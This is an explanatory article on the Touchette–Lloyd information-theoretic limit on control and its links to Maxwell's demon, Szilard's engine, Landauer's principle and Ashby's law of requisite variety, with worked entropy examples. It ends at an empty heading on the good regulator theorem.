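# The Touchette–Lloyd Information-Theoretic Limits of Control

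## What does the Touchette–Lloyd bound say, and why is it true?

The Touchette–Lloyd bound is a theorem in control theory, the study of how one device can steer another system. A controller that gathers n bits of information by measuring a system can remove at most n more bits of uncertainty from that system than the best controller that gathers none. Hugo Touchette, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Seth Lloyd, a mechanical engineering professor there, published the theorem in 2000. The phrase "best controller that gathers none" has a precise and slightly surprising definition, and readers who miss it will think the theorem is stronger than it is.

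In the master's thesis *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, Touchette (2000) explained the idea with a railway signalman. Two tracks meet at a junction and continue as one. The signalman's lever has one position for each incoming track, and a train crashes if the lever is in the wrong position. Suppose trains come from either track equally often. A signalman who sets the lever without looking will lose half of them. One who learns which track the next train is on can bring every train through, and needs one yes-or-no answer per train to do so. With eight tracks, the signalman needs three answers per train. Now suppose engineers rebuild the junction so that both tracks run together into the outgoing line. Every train then gets through without a signalman. So an outcome can become predictable because somebody looked, or because the layout of the tracks leaves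 only one outcome, and the bound has a separate term for each.

Entropy is the measure of uncertainty here. For a system whose state X takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

with logarithms to base 2, which gives an answer in bits. Entropy is zero when the state is certain and log n when n states are equally likely. Two equally busy tracks give 1 bit; if nine trains in ten come from the first track, the figure drops to about 0.47.

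Let C stand for the controller's state, which determines its action, and let H(X|C) be the average entropy of X that remains for someone who knows C. The mutual information

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

is then the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when the two are independent. Control engineers call a controller open-loop if it chooses its action independently of the system's actual state, so that I(X;C) = 0, and closed-loop if its action depends on a measurement. The plainer names "blind" and "sighted" come from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a tutorial on the theorem. Sight in this sense need not involve a sensor pointed at the system. Touchette observed that a controller which calculates the present state from what it knew earlier is also closed-loop, because its actions still carry information about X.

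The theorem concerns the entropy reduction H(X) − H(X'), where X' is the state after the action. The second term is H(X') rather than H(X'|C) because control has to reduce uncertainty even for people who never see the measurement. A signalman who looks down the line but does nothing knows where the train is, but he doesn't prevent any crashes. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a signalman who always chose the wrong lever position would make the fate of each train perfectly predictable. The theorem is about the ability to limit entropy, which Touchette and Lloyd treated as a prerequisite of control.

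The work grew out of a 1996 paper by Lloyd and Jean-Jacques Slotine, which applied Shannon entropy and algorithmic information to problems of control and estimation. The theorem first appeared in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a four-page letter published in *Physical Review Letters* on 7 February 2000. In MIT News' *MIT researcher proposes ways to control chaotic systems*, Lloyd put the question as "How much is the information worth to allow me to do better?" Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper in *Physica A*, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is the one to work from because it has a fuller model, a different proof and an explicit definition of the blind controller's best performance.

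### The model

The 2004 model describes one step of control as two communication channels in a row. A communication channel, in Shannon's sense, is a table of probabilities for each output given each input. The sensor channel p(c|x) gives the probability that the controller ends up in state c when the system is in state x. The actuation channel p(x'|x,c) gives the probability that the system then moves to x'. Together with the starting distribution they fix everything:

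p(x,x',c) = p(x) p(c|x) p(x'|x,c).

For a blind controller, p(c) replaces p(c|x). The comparison with a sighted controller is fair because both have the same actuation rules p(x'|x,c) and differ only in whether their choice of action can depend on x. Touchette and Lloyd merged the sensor and actuator into a single variable C, which assumes a noiseless link between them.

For a fixed c, the actuation rules describe what one action does to the system. One-to-one actions rearrange the states without merging any, so they leave entropy unchanged. The signalman's original junction is one-to-one for a fixed lever position, since one track leads to the outgoing line and the other to a crash. Many-to-one actions send several states to the same state, as the rebuilt junction does, and can lower entropy without any measurement. One-to-many actions have a random result, perhaps because the lever sometimes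 sticks, and can raise entropy.

Perfect controllability and perfect observability, two standard notions in control theory, can also be defined using entropy. A system is perfectly controllable at x if, for every target x', some action takes x to x' with certainty. Touchette and Lloyd proved that this holds exactly when some rule for choosing actions, p(c|x), gives every x' a non-zero probability and makes H(X'|x,C) = 0, meaning that the starting state and the action together determine the result. When this entropy is above zero, it measures how imprecise the actuator is. Its average over starting states, under the best choice of actions, cannot exceed the entropy of the noise acting on the system. A system is perfectly observable if no two states ever produce the same sensor reading, or H(X|C) = 0. A system with both properties can go from any state to any chosen state without error, so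 the bound is of interest mainly for systems that are only partly controllable or observable.

The smallest example in both papers is the controlled-NOT, a logic gate that flips one bit or leaves it alone depending on the value of another. The system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(X) = 1. The controller has two actions, "keep" and "flip". A blind controller that always keeps or always flips the bit leaves it as uncertain as before, so it removes 0 bits of entropy. If the controller has a perfect sensor, so that C = X, it can keep a 0 and flip a 1. The final state is then always 0, so H(X') = 0 and the controller has removed 1 bit. Each action on its own only rearranges the two states and cannot reduce entropy, so the reduction comes from applying different actions to different states.

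### A blind controller gains nothing by randomizing

We will compare sighted control with the best blind control, which can always be achieved with a single fixed action. Random mixtures of actions are never necessary here, although the best strategy in a game often requires them.

For a blind controller that takes action c with probability p(c), let H(X'|c) be the entropy of the final state when the action is c. Two inequalities settle the matter. Knowing the action can only reduce average uncertainty about the result, so H(X') ≥ H(X'|C). And H(X'|C) is an average of the numbers H(X'|c), so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Hence

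H(X) − H(X') ≤ H(X) − H(X'|C) ≤ max over c of [H(X) − H(X'|c)].

The right-hand side is what a controller achieves by always taking the best action. A mixture of actions can match this value if the actions are equally good and lead to the same final distribution, but cannot exceed it.

Mixing actions at random can increase the system's final entropy. For example, suppose a controlled-NOT acts on a bit that is 0 with probability 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Always keeping the bit or always flipping it leaves the entropy unchanged. Choosing between the two with a fair coin makes the final bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy rises to 1 bit. The additional 0.53 bits come from the controller's own randomness.

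### The bound and its 2004 proof

Define the open-loop baseline, B for short, as the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve with the given actuation rules, over all possible starting distributions:

B = max over p(x) and c of [H(X) − H(X'|c)].

The theorem is that every closed-loop controller using those rules satisfies

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + I(X;C).

The 2004 proof rests on the observation that a sighted controller is equivalent to a collection of blind ones, one for each action. When the controller takes a particular action c, the system's starting state follows p(x|c) rather than p(x), because the controller chose c in response to something about the state. Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = p(c|x)p(x)/p(c). Across these cases, the controller acts exactly as a blind controller would if it always took action c on a system that started from p(x|c).

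From there the argument is short.

1. B limits every blind controller on every starting distribution, including p(x|c). So for each c, H(X|c) − H(X'|c) ≤ B.
2. Averaging over c with weights p(c) gives H(X|C) − H(X'|C) ≤ B.
3. Since H(X') ≥ H(X'|C), it follows that H(X') ≥ H(X|C) − B.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(X') ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B, and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

The proof needs only the definition of entropy and the fact that conditioning cannot raise entropy on average. It uses no physics and does not assume that the system is linear or the noise Gaussian.

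It also shows where a controller falls short of the limit. Adding and subtracting the conditional entropies gives an exact account of what any controller achieves:

H(X) − H(X') = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X'|C)] − I(X';C).

The first term is the information gathered. The bracket is the average reduction that the actions produce, each on its own share of cases, and the bound replaces it with B, the largest value it could have. The last term is a loss. If one can still tell from the final state which action the controller took, the groups of cases that received different actions still have different distributions of final states, and some of the uncertainty that the sensor resolved remains. In the controlled-NOT example the three terms are 1, 0 and 0, and the controller meets the bound exactly. Touchette and Lloyd proved more generally that when every action changes entropy by the same amount,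 whether or not it is based on a measurement, a controller reaches the limit if and only if I(X';C) = 0.

The theorem sets only an upper limit on how much each bit of information can help, so a controller may fall far short of it. As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* points out, no amount of mutual information helps if the action has no effect on the system, and a controller can also use good information badly and do worse than a blind one. Processing a sensor's reading does not raise the limit, because no calculation on the reading alone can increase the information it carries about X. This is a standard result called the data-processing inequality, which Touchette cited in this connection.

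### The earlier proof from conservation of entropy

In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd derived the same inequality with a more physical argument. They imagined adding an auxiliary system, or "ancilla", to the controlled system and the controller, chosen so that the three together form a closed system whose evolution is one-to-one. Such an ancilla exists for any actuation rule. For example, the many-to-one action "set the bit to 0" becomes one-to-one if an ancilla that starts at 0 swaps contents with the bit, because the ancilla then holds the bit's old value. A random action becomes deterministic if the ancilla holds the result of the coin toss that decides it. The ancilla may correspond to a real environment or may be only a mathematical device.

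Call the controller and ancilla together R, for the rest. One-to-one evolution conserves total entropy, so H(X,R) = H(X',R'). Because a joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the mutual information, this rearranges to

H(X) − H(X') = [H(R') − H(R)] − I(X';R') + I(X;R).

The system's entropy can fall only if the entropy of the rest of the world rises or the controller uses a correlation with the system that existed before the action. The mutual information I(X;R) measures this correlation. For a blind controller, I(X;R) = 0, so the entropy reduction is at most the open-loop maximum. The bound for a sighted controller is the open-loop maximum plus I(X;R).

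This proof explains why the theorem resembles the physics of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that cools a gas by watching its molecules. However, it relies on more assumptions than the 2004 proof. The ancilla must start out independent of both the system and the controller, or I(X;R) would exceed I(X;C) and the controller would be getting help from a source that the bound does not count. Touchette and Lloyd also passed quickly over one step. They took the largest value of the first two terms under blind control and used it as the limit under sighted control too. But a sighted controller applies each action to a different selection of states, and an action may do much better on its own selection than on the full range. The step holds only if the open-loop maximum already allows for every such selection, which is explicit in the 2004 definition but not in the letter.

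### Why the baseline ranges over all starting distributions

The inequality is false if it compares a sighted controller with the best blind controller of the same system under the same initial uncertainty, as a simple rule shows, although this comparison would be more natural.

Suppose a system's states are the 32 strings of five bits, and the controller acts by naming a string. If the named string matches the current state, the system moves to 00000. Otherwise, it moves uniformly at random to one of the other 31 strings. Let X be one of two equally likely strings, so that H(X) = 1. A controller that sees the current string can name it, which sends the system to 00000 and reduces the entropy by 1 bit. A blind controller, which cannot see the string, does best by naming one of the two. Half the time the system goes to 00000, and half the time it goes to one of the other 31 strings, so the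 final entropy is 1 + ½ log 31, or about 3.48 bits. Blind control has therefore added about 2.48 bits. If we used this blind reduction of −2.48 bits as the baseline, the inequality would limit the controller that sees the string to a reduction of −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but it actually removes 1 bit.

The true baseline for this rule is 0. Suppose a blind controller always names the string a, and let q be the probability that the system starts there. The final state is 00000 with probability q and otherwise uniform over 31 strings. The starting state is a with probability q and otherwise spread over the 31 strings other than a. A uniform spread has the highest entropy, so the final entropy is never below the starting entropy. The two are equal when, for example, the system is certain to start in a. With B = 0 and I(X;C) = 1, the limit is 1 bit, which the sighted controller achieves.

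| Equally likely starting strings | H(X) | Best blind reduction | Reduction with full sight | B + I(X;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.48 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −2.53 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Blind control leaves the entropy unchanged at both ends of the table but increases it in the middle, where the starting string has some order and the controller knows too little about the string to preserve it. Observing the string turns a middle case into a collection of first-row cases, each with a known starting string, so the baseline has to include the first row even when the system never starts there.

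The same trap arises in an example with a piston that Touchette presented as an apparent counterexample to the theorem. A particle is equally likely to be in any of N cells of a box, and a sensor reports only whether it is in the left or the right half, which is 1 bit. The action "left" squeezes a particle in the left half into the first cell but lets a particle in the right half wander over the whole box. The action "right" is the mirror image. With eight cells, H(X) = 3 bits. The sighted controller leaves the particle in the first or the last cell, removing 2 bits. A blind controller working from the same uniform start removes only about 0.78 bits, and adding the sensor's 1 bit still gives less than 2. But after the measurement the particle is somewhere among four cells, and the matching action squeezes those four into one. A baseline that includes such a start is at least 2 bits, which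 puts the limit at 3 bits or more, so the controller satisfies the bound. It falls at least 1 bit short of the limit because the final cell still reveals which way the piston moved, which is the loss I(X';C) in the exact account above.

Touchette noted that, for a particular controller, the maximum need only cover the starting distribution p(x) and the distributions p(x|c) that the sensor produces, since the proof uses no others. This can give a tighter limit, but it requires knowing how the sensor works.

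The definition affects how to read the popular summary of the theorem, "one bit of control per bit of information". In the two-string case, a controller with one bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy, while the best blind controller of the same system adds 2.48, so the advantage is about 3.48 bits. The theorem permits this because its one-bit-per-bit limit is measured from the most entropy that blind control could remove from the most favourable starting distribution, and a real system may start far from that distribution.

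## How much is a measured bit worth in control systems and heat engines?

A measured bit removes a full bit of entropy only if the controller wastes none of it. In their 2004 paper Touchette and Lloyd defined a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what open-loop control could, divided by the information it gathers:

η = [H_open(X') − H_closed(X')] / I(X;C).

H_open(X') is the lowest final entropy that a blind controller can reach. Because the formula compares both controllers from the same start, η can exceed 1, as in the earlier example with two equally likely strings, where it comes to 3.48. But if the actions only shift or rearrange the system's states, the best blind controller removes exactly 0 bits from any start, and 1 is a real ceiling. The exact account of entropy reduction then simplifies to

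η = 1 − I(X';C)/I(X;C).

If every action changes entropy by the same fixed amount, the wasted share is the loss term I(X';C) divided by the information gathered, so I(X';C) = 0 is necessary and sufficient for full efficiency. It is not sufficient if the amounts vary. For example, a controller that measures the state and then scrambles it completely leaves X' independent of C but wastes all the information it gathered.

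### Noisy sensors

The keep-or-flip controller reached the limit with a perfect sensor. Suppose its sensor now errs 10% of the time, and the controller still keeps the bit on a reading of 0 and flips it on a reading of 1. The final bit is 0 when the sensor was right and 1 when it was wrong, so the final entropy is 0.47 bits whatever the starting distribution. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sensor supplied 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information and the controller removed 0.53 bits of entropy. The sensor is poor, but the controller wastes nothing. (A sensor that always errs would be as good as a perfect one, because the final bit would always be 1.)

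If the bit instead starts at 0 with probability 0.9, the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits of information, but the controller removes no entropy. The bit's entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after control. A reading of 0 is right 98.8% of the time, but a reading of 1 is right only half the time, since true 1s are as rare as sensor errors. Flipping on a reading of 1 therefore spoils the bit as often as it corrects it, and no other rule for using the reading does better. A gambler betting on the bit could profit from the 0.21 bits, but keeping and flipping cannot turn them into lower entropy. If the bit starts out even more predictable, trusting the sensor raises the entropy, from 0.08 bits to 0.47 when the starting probability is 99%.

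Engineers face the same problem in proportional control, where the correction is proportional to the measured error. Suppose the true error X has a Gaussian distribution with variance P, and the sensor adds independent Gaussian noise Z with variance N. The controller subtracts the whole reading C = X + Z from the true error, leaving a new error X' = −Z. This removes ½ log(P/N) bits of entropy, while the sensor supplies ½ log(1 + P/N) bits of information. When P = N, the sensor supplies 0.5 bits of information, but the correction removes no entropy.

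Touchette and Lloyd showed that the controller becomes fully efficient if it subtracts only a fraction P/(P+N) of the reading. This fraction, called the gain, is ½ when P = N. The variance of the final error is then P/4 + N/4, half the initial variance, and the entropy falls by the full 0.5 bits. With the same sensor at full gain, the controller overreacts to noise, so a large correction tends to overshoot and the final error still depends on the correction. At the lower gain, the final error is independent of the correction.

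A sensor with limited resolution but no noise doesn't need this adjustment. If X is uniform over 8 centimetres and the sensor reports which 1-centimetre cell contains it, subtracting the cell's midpoint leaves an error uniform over 1 centimetre. The controller therefore uses 3 bits of information to remove 3 bits of entropy.

### Feedback control of a chaotic system

In these examples, a blind controller could at least keep the entropy unchanged. Near an unstable point of a chaotic system, every available action adds entropy, so a controller needs information just to prevent the entropy from rising.

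Touchette and Lloyd simulated this case with the logistic map, x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 − x_n), a simple equation that is chaotic for many values of r. A state exactly at the fixed point x* = 1 − 1/r stays there, but any small deviation grows. Their controller used a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990. When the measured state is close to x*, the controller adjusts r slightly, in proportion to the measured distance from x*.

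The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast the system amplifies small differences. On average, an interval of possible states grows by a factor of e^λ per step, which adds λ nats of entropy (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The open-loop baseline is therefore −λ, and a controller must gather at least λ nats per step to hold the entropy constant. If the sensor reports only which cell of width ε_m contains the state, the controller cannot confine the state to an interval narrower than e^λ ε_m. At r = 3.7825 the exponent is 0.4088 nats, so the controlled interval must be at least 1.5 times as wide as a sensor cell. If the sensor instead has Gaussian noise of variance N, the variance of the controlled state must be at least (e^{2λ} − 1)N. Each of the four target points has its own exponent, which determines its limits.

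| Target x* | r | λ (nats) | Minimum interval ÷ sensor cell | Minimum variance ÷ noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 0.1745 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 0.3461 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 0.4088 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 0.5488 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Touchette and Lloyd estimated the entropy from histograms of about 10,000 controlled trajectories. With the coarse-grained sensor, the controlled intervals were slightly wider than the limit at all four targets. With the Gaussian sensor, the variance was well above the limit and approached it only as the noise vanished. They attributed this gap to the same waste that affects a proportional controller with Gaussian noise.

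The limit is only approximate. The Lyapunov exponent averages the stretching over the whole range of the map, but the controller keeps the state near x*, where each step stretches a small interval by a factor of r − 2. At r = 3.7825 that factor is 1.78, compared with the 1.5 implied by the Lyapunov exponent. So part of the gap for both sensors exists because the limit is too low for tight control, not because information is wasted.

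### Other goals and continuous control

Engineers usually want to minimize something other than entropy, such as the average squared distance from a target. Delvenne and Sandberg (2013), in *Towards a thermodynamics of control*, extended the analysis to general convex costs. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, adapted it to turbulent flow, which has too many variables to control them all. They applied the entropies only to a quantity of interest, such as drag. Their method places sensors where the readings share the most information with that quantity, then tunes the actuators to bring the quantity's distribution close to a desired one. They used the method to look for the best way to reduce drag in a channel by modifying the flow at the walls.

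How much a bit is worth also depends on the measure of performance. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) reviews results on feedback ratchets, in which a controller switches a periodic potential on and off to turn the random motion of small particles into a steady drift. Compared with the best blind control, I bits per measurement can raise the power output by at most a constant times I, but the limit on the extra drift grows only with the square root of I, so a hundredfold cut in information lowers that limit only tenfold. When a controller measures repeatedly, successive readings overlap, and only the new information in each one counts. The total entropy reduction due to information is the sum of the terms I(X_k; C_k | C_1, …, C_{k−1}), each of which excludes what the earlier actions already reflected.

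Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that a controller holding a system steady indefinitely must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to grow if control stopped. The reasoning is the same as for the logistic-map limit, but it uses the actual distribution of the controlled state instead of an average exponent. The bound also covers stable but noisy systems, for which the older data rate theorem gives no useful limit.

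Their simplest example is a bit that flips at random at a rate γ. To keep it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, a controller needs at least (2ρ − 1)γ ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] nats of information per unit of time. If γ is one flip per second, the minimum is 0.49 bits per second for ρ = 70%, 2.5 for 90% and 6.5 for 99%. The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips a bit that is already correct. For the 70% target, it flips the bit at a rate of 0.43 per second while the bit is 0. Its flips are statistically the same as the random flips run backwards in time. Leighton and colleagues showed that this strategy meets the bound exactly whenever the uncontrolled changes do not depend on the state.

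### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In a physical system at a fixed temperature, a reduction in entropy can be used to extract work, so a measured bit has a value in joules. Maxwell's demon, which James Clerk Maxwell described in *Theory of Heat* (1871), is a closed-loop controller that guards a small door between two vessels of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one vessel grows hotter and the other colder without any work. This appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

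Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single bit in 1929. His engine is a box that holds one molecule and stays at temperature T.

1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. A measurement shows which half contains the molecule, which is 1 bit.
3. The molecule pushes the partition slowly towards the empty side and lifts a weight. Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy it gives up.
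4. The molecule has the whole box again, and the cycle can restart.

Each cycle yields kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Touchette and Lloyd obtained the same value per bit by multiplying the bound in their theorem by kT ln 2. The heat that a controller using measurements can extract and convert to work exceeds the open-loop maximum by at most kT ln 2 for each bit of information.

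An unreliable sensor reduces the work the engine can extract. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the measurement supplies 0.53 bits, so the limit is 0.53 kT ln 2. The operator can reach this limit by stopping the partition when the side that probably contains the molecule fills 90% of the box. The engine then gains kT ln 1.8 when the reading is right and loses kT ln 5 when it is wrong, so its average gain equals the limit. If the operator moved the partition all the way, one time in ten they would be squeezing the molecule towards zero volume, and the work required has no upper limit. Stopping early is the counterpart of lowering the gain in the proportional controller.

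Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved a general limit on the work W that feedback can extract:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I,

with I in nats. ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, and −ΔF is the limit that the second law sets without feedback. The proof covers both quantum and classical measurements. It assumes that the system begins and ends in thermal equilibrium, though it may be far from equilibrium in between, and that each action conserves the combined entropy of the system and its heat baths. On that assumption the open-loop baseline for system and baths together is 0, which leaves only the information term. Reaching the limit requires that the state after the action not depend on the measurement's outcome, much as full efficiency requires I(X';C) = 0. Sagawa and Ueda also showed that feedback can raise the efficiency of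 an engine running between two temperatures above the Carnot limit, the maximum for engines without feedback.

The Touchette–Lloyd bound does not depend on this physics, but it is measured in bits and does not limit work on its own. Sagawa and Ueda's bound limits work but relies on narrower assumptions. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) points out that measurement and feedback processes in general need not satisfy those assumptions.

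### The cost of measuring and erasing

If Szilard's engine could run for ever with no other effect, it would turn heat from a single source entirely into work, which the second law forbids. Charles Bennett argued that this cannot happen because the demon has to clear its memory before each new cycle. According to Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work on average, so erasure would use up all the work the engine gains.

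Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, found that this explanation holds only for symmetric memories. Let H be the entropy of the measurement outcomes in nats, and ΔF_M the average change in the memory's free energy when it stores an outcome. Their limits are

W_measure ≥ −kT(H − I) + ΔF_M and W_erase ≥ kT·H − ΔF_M.

Measurement or erasure alone can take zero or even negative work, but H and ΔF_M cancel in the sum, leaving W_measure + W_erase ≥ kT·I. The bound kT·I is also the most work that the information can add to the engine's output, so the engine and its memory together obey the ordinary second law.

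One example is a memory made of two compartments with a particle in one of them. If the compartments are the same size, measurement can require no work, and erasure takes kT ln 2. If one compartment takes up four-fifths of the volume, erasure can require no work, but measurement takes kT ln 2 on average. Changing the memory's design shifts the required work between measurement and erasure but cannot eliminate it.

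### Information engines in the laboratory

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) showed that information can be converted into energy, using a Brownian particle, which is small enough for thermal motion to push it around. Some of the particle's random jumps take it to a higher energy. The researchers tracked its position and used feedback to exploit these upward jumps, so that the particle gained free energy. They measured both the information used and the energy obtained, so they could compare the two directly.

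The kT ln 2 exchange rate is a limit for slow, reversible operation. *Thermodynamic optimization of finite-time feedback protocols for Markov jump systems* (2025) gives the minimum entropy an engine produces when it uses a given amount of information in a limited time. According to *Entropic balance with feedback control* (2025), a bound calculated from noisy measurement outcomes stays valid but becomes looser as the outcomes become coarser.

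In 2021, Saha and colleagues reported an engine that uses information to lift a bead against gravity. A laser trap holds the bead while thermal motion shakes it up and down. After a suitable upward fluctuation, the controller moves the trap's centre to an equal distance on the other side of the bead, which does no work on the bead. Repeated moves ratchet the bead upwards, and heat from the surroundings supplies the energy.

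Leighton and colleagues calculated how much information such an engine needs, using a bead that takes 0.8 milliseconds to settle in its trap and a controller that acts about every 20 microseconds. Let q be the heat extracted per settling time, in units of kT, and i the information gathered in that time, in nats. Their limit is

q + (q/δ)² ≤ i/(1 + i),

where δ, the scaled weight of the bead, is 0.8. One nat per settling time allows at most 0.33 kT of heat, although the second law alone would permit 1 kT. Ten nats raise the ceiling only to 0.51 kT, and no amount of information raises it above 0.54 kT, or about 680 kT per second. The bead needs time to settle between moves, and knowing its position more precisely does not make it settle faster. In simulations, the mirror-image rule of the 2021 engine fell well short of this ceiling. A rule that let the trap and the bead exchange energy temporarily,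 as long as the average work stayed at zero, came close to it.

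## How does the bound relate to Ashby's law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem?

In 1956, forty-four years before Touchette and Lloyd published their bound, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a similar limit by counting the entries in a table. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He called the limit the law of requisite variety and presented it in chapter 11 of his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, then returned to it in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications*. The law, when written in terms of entropy, is a special case of the Touchette–Lloyd bound.

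### Ashby's table

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance D determines the row. The regulator sees the row and chooses a column, its response R, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome E. The regulator tries to keep the outcome constant, or at least within a small acceptable set. Ashby considered only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If the regulator always gives the same response in such a table, different disturbances always produce different outcomes.

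If the table has r rows and c columns, the regulator cannot keep the number of different outcomes below r/c. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so at most c times in the whole table, and it can therefore take care of at most c rows. In Ashby's example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. If V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

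V_E ≥ V_D − V_R.

Ashby admitted that the law is obvious in simple cases. A press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance needs at least twenty camera settings to make all the negatives look alike. He thought the law was more useful for large systems. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of 10 million. Ten signallers bring the general 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, but the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders. Even perfect intelligence would therefore let the general counter less than 4% of the enemy's variety.

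### The link to the Touchette–Lloyd bound

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that are not equally likely:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

A slightly different route gives a sharper result. When the response is fixed and no outcome repeats, each outcome corresponds to exactly one disturbance, so H(E|R) = H(D|R). Conditioning cannot raise entropy on average, so

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

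This is sharper because I(D;R) = H(R) − H(R|D), which is never more than H(R). Ashby's proof includes an equivalent inequality, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). He then set H(R|D) to zero, which makes the response a function of the disturbance, to find the outcome's lowest possible entropy.

To relate this to the Touchette–Lloyd bound, let the disturbance D be X, the response R be C, and the outcome E be X'. The 2004 proof does not require X and X' to describe the same object. A fixed response only relabels the disturbances, so the open-loop baseline B is zero and the bound becomes H(D) − H(E) ≤ I(D;R), the inequality above.

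Ashby also considered tables in which each outcome in a column occurs k times, which lowers the minimum by log k. In the Touchette–Lloyd bound, this reduction appears as the baseline B, which equals log k when k is the largest number of times that any outcome occurs in any one column. A blind regulator achieves this reduction when the k disturbances that lead to that outcome in that column are equally likely and no others occur.

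The Touchette–Lloyd bound is more general than Ashby's law because its actuation rules can be random. Ashby dealt with a noisy table by treating the noise as another component of D. Touchette and Lloyd left the noise in the actuation rules, which is why their baseline can be negative. They did not present their theorem as an extension of Ashby's. They do not cite him in their 2000 letter, and in the 2004 paper they mention him only in passing, among writers who had described controllers as users of information.

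Ashby compared his law with Claude Shannon's Theorem 10, which concerns a noisy channel with a second channel added to carry corrections. A suitable code can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the correction channel's capacity is at least as large as the noise. Ashby equated the noise with the disturbance, the correction channel with the regulator, and the message with a constant. Krippendorff called the theorem an isomorph of Ashby's law in a definition reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*.

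However, only the negative half of Shannon's theorem carries over, because a regulator cannot choose its table the way an engineer can choose a code. Suppose a table has two disturbances, two responses and four different outcomes. According to the law, the regulator has enough variety to hold the outcome constant, but it cannot do so because no outcome appears twice in the table.

### Eight disturbances and two responses

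The difference between H(R) and I(D;R) matters when a regulator varies its responses but has little information about the disturbance. Suppose the disturbance is one of eight equally likely three-bit strings, so that H(D) = 3. The regulator can leave the string unchanged or flip its first bit, and the resulting string is the outcome. Neither response sends two strings to the same outcome, so B = 0.

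An informed regulator flips the first bit whenever it is 1, so that bit always ends at 0. This leaves four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits of entropy. A regulator that chooses its response by coin toss leaves all eight outcomes equally likely, or 3 bits, which is no better than doing nothing. Both regulators use their two responses equally often, so H(R) = 1 for each, and Ashby's form gives both a minimum of 2 bits.

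| Regulator's rule | H(R) | I(D;R) | H(D) − H(R) | H(D) − I(D;R) | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Flip if the first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a sensor that errs 10% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 2 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Flip if the second bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The rule in the last row gathers a full bit of information but gains nothing from it, because the second bit doesn't indicate whether the first needs flipping. The second bit also remains in the outcome, so the outcome reveals which response the regulator gave. The loss term from the exact account of entropy reduction, here I(E;R), is therefore 1 bit and cancels the information gathered.

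### Passive defences

Ashby summed up his law in the phrase "variety can destroy variety", but he knew that other things could too. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blow to a negligible disturbance without any information about them, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. In the Touchette–Lloyd bound, the shell's effect contributes to B, and the information the fencer gains by watching contributes to I(X;C).

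Critics of the law have concentrated on cases like the shell. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall spontaneously, citing a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, raising or lowering its rate of random movement. The example is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium that repeatedly chooses between two actions has far more than two sequences of behaviour available. But variety can fall spontaneously, which is the reason for the log k term.

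Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could lead designers to miss other options. Ashby would have agreed in part, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and only states how a table can be arranged. But designers do need to check whether a real system's table is free of repeats. If it has repeats, they may be able to add passive protection, such as a thicker shell, instead of more sensors and responses.

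### The good regulator theorem

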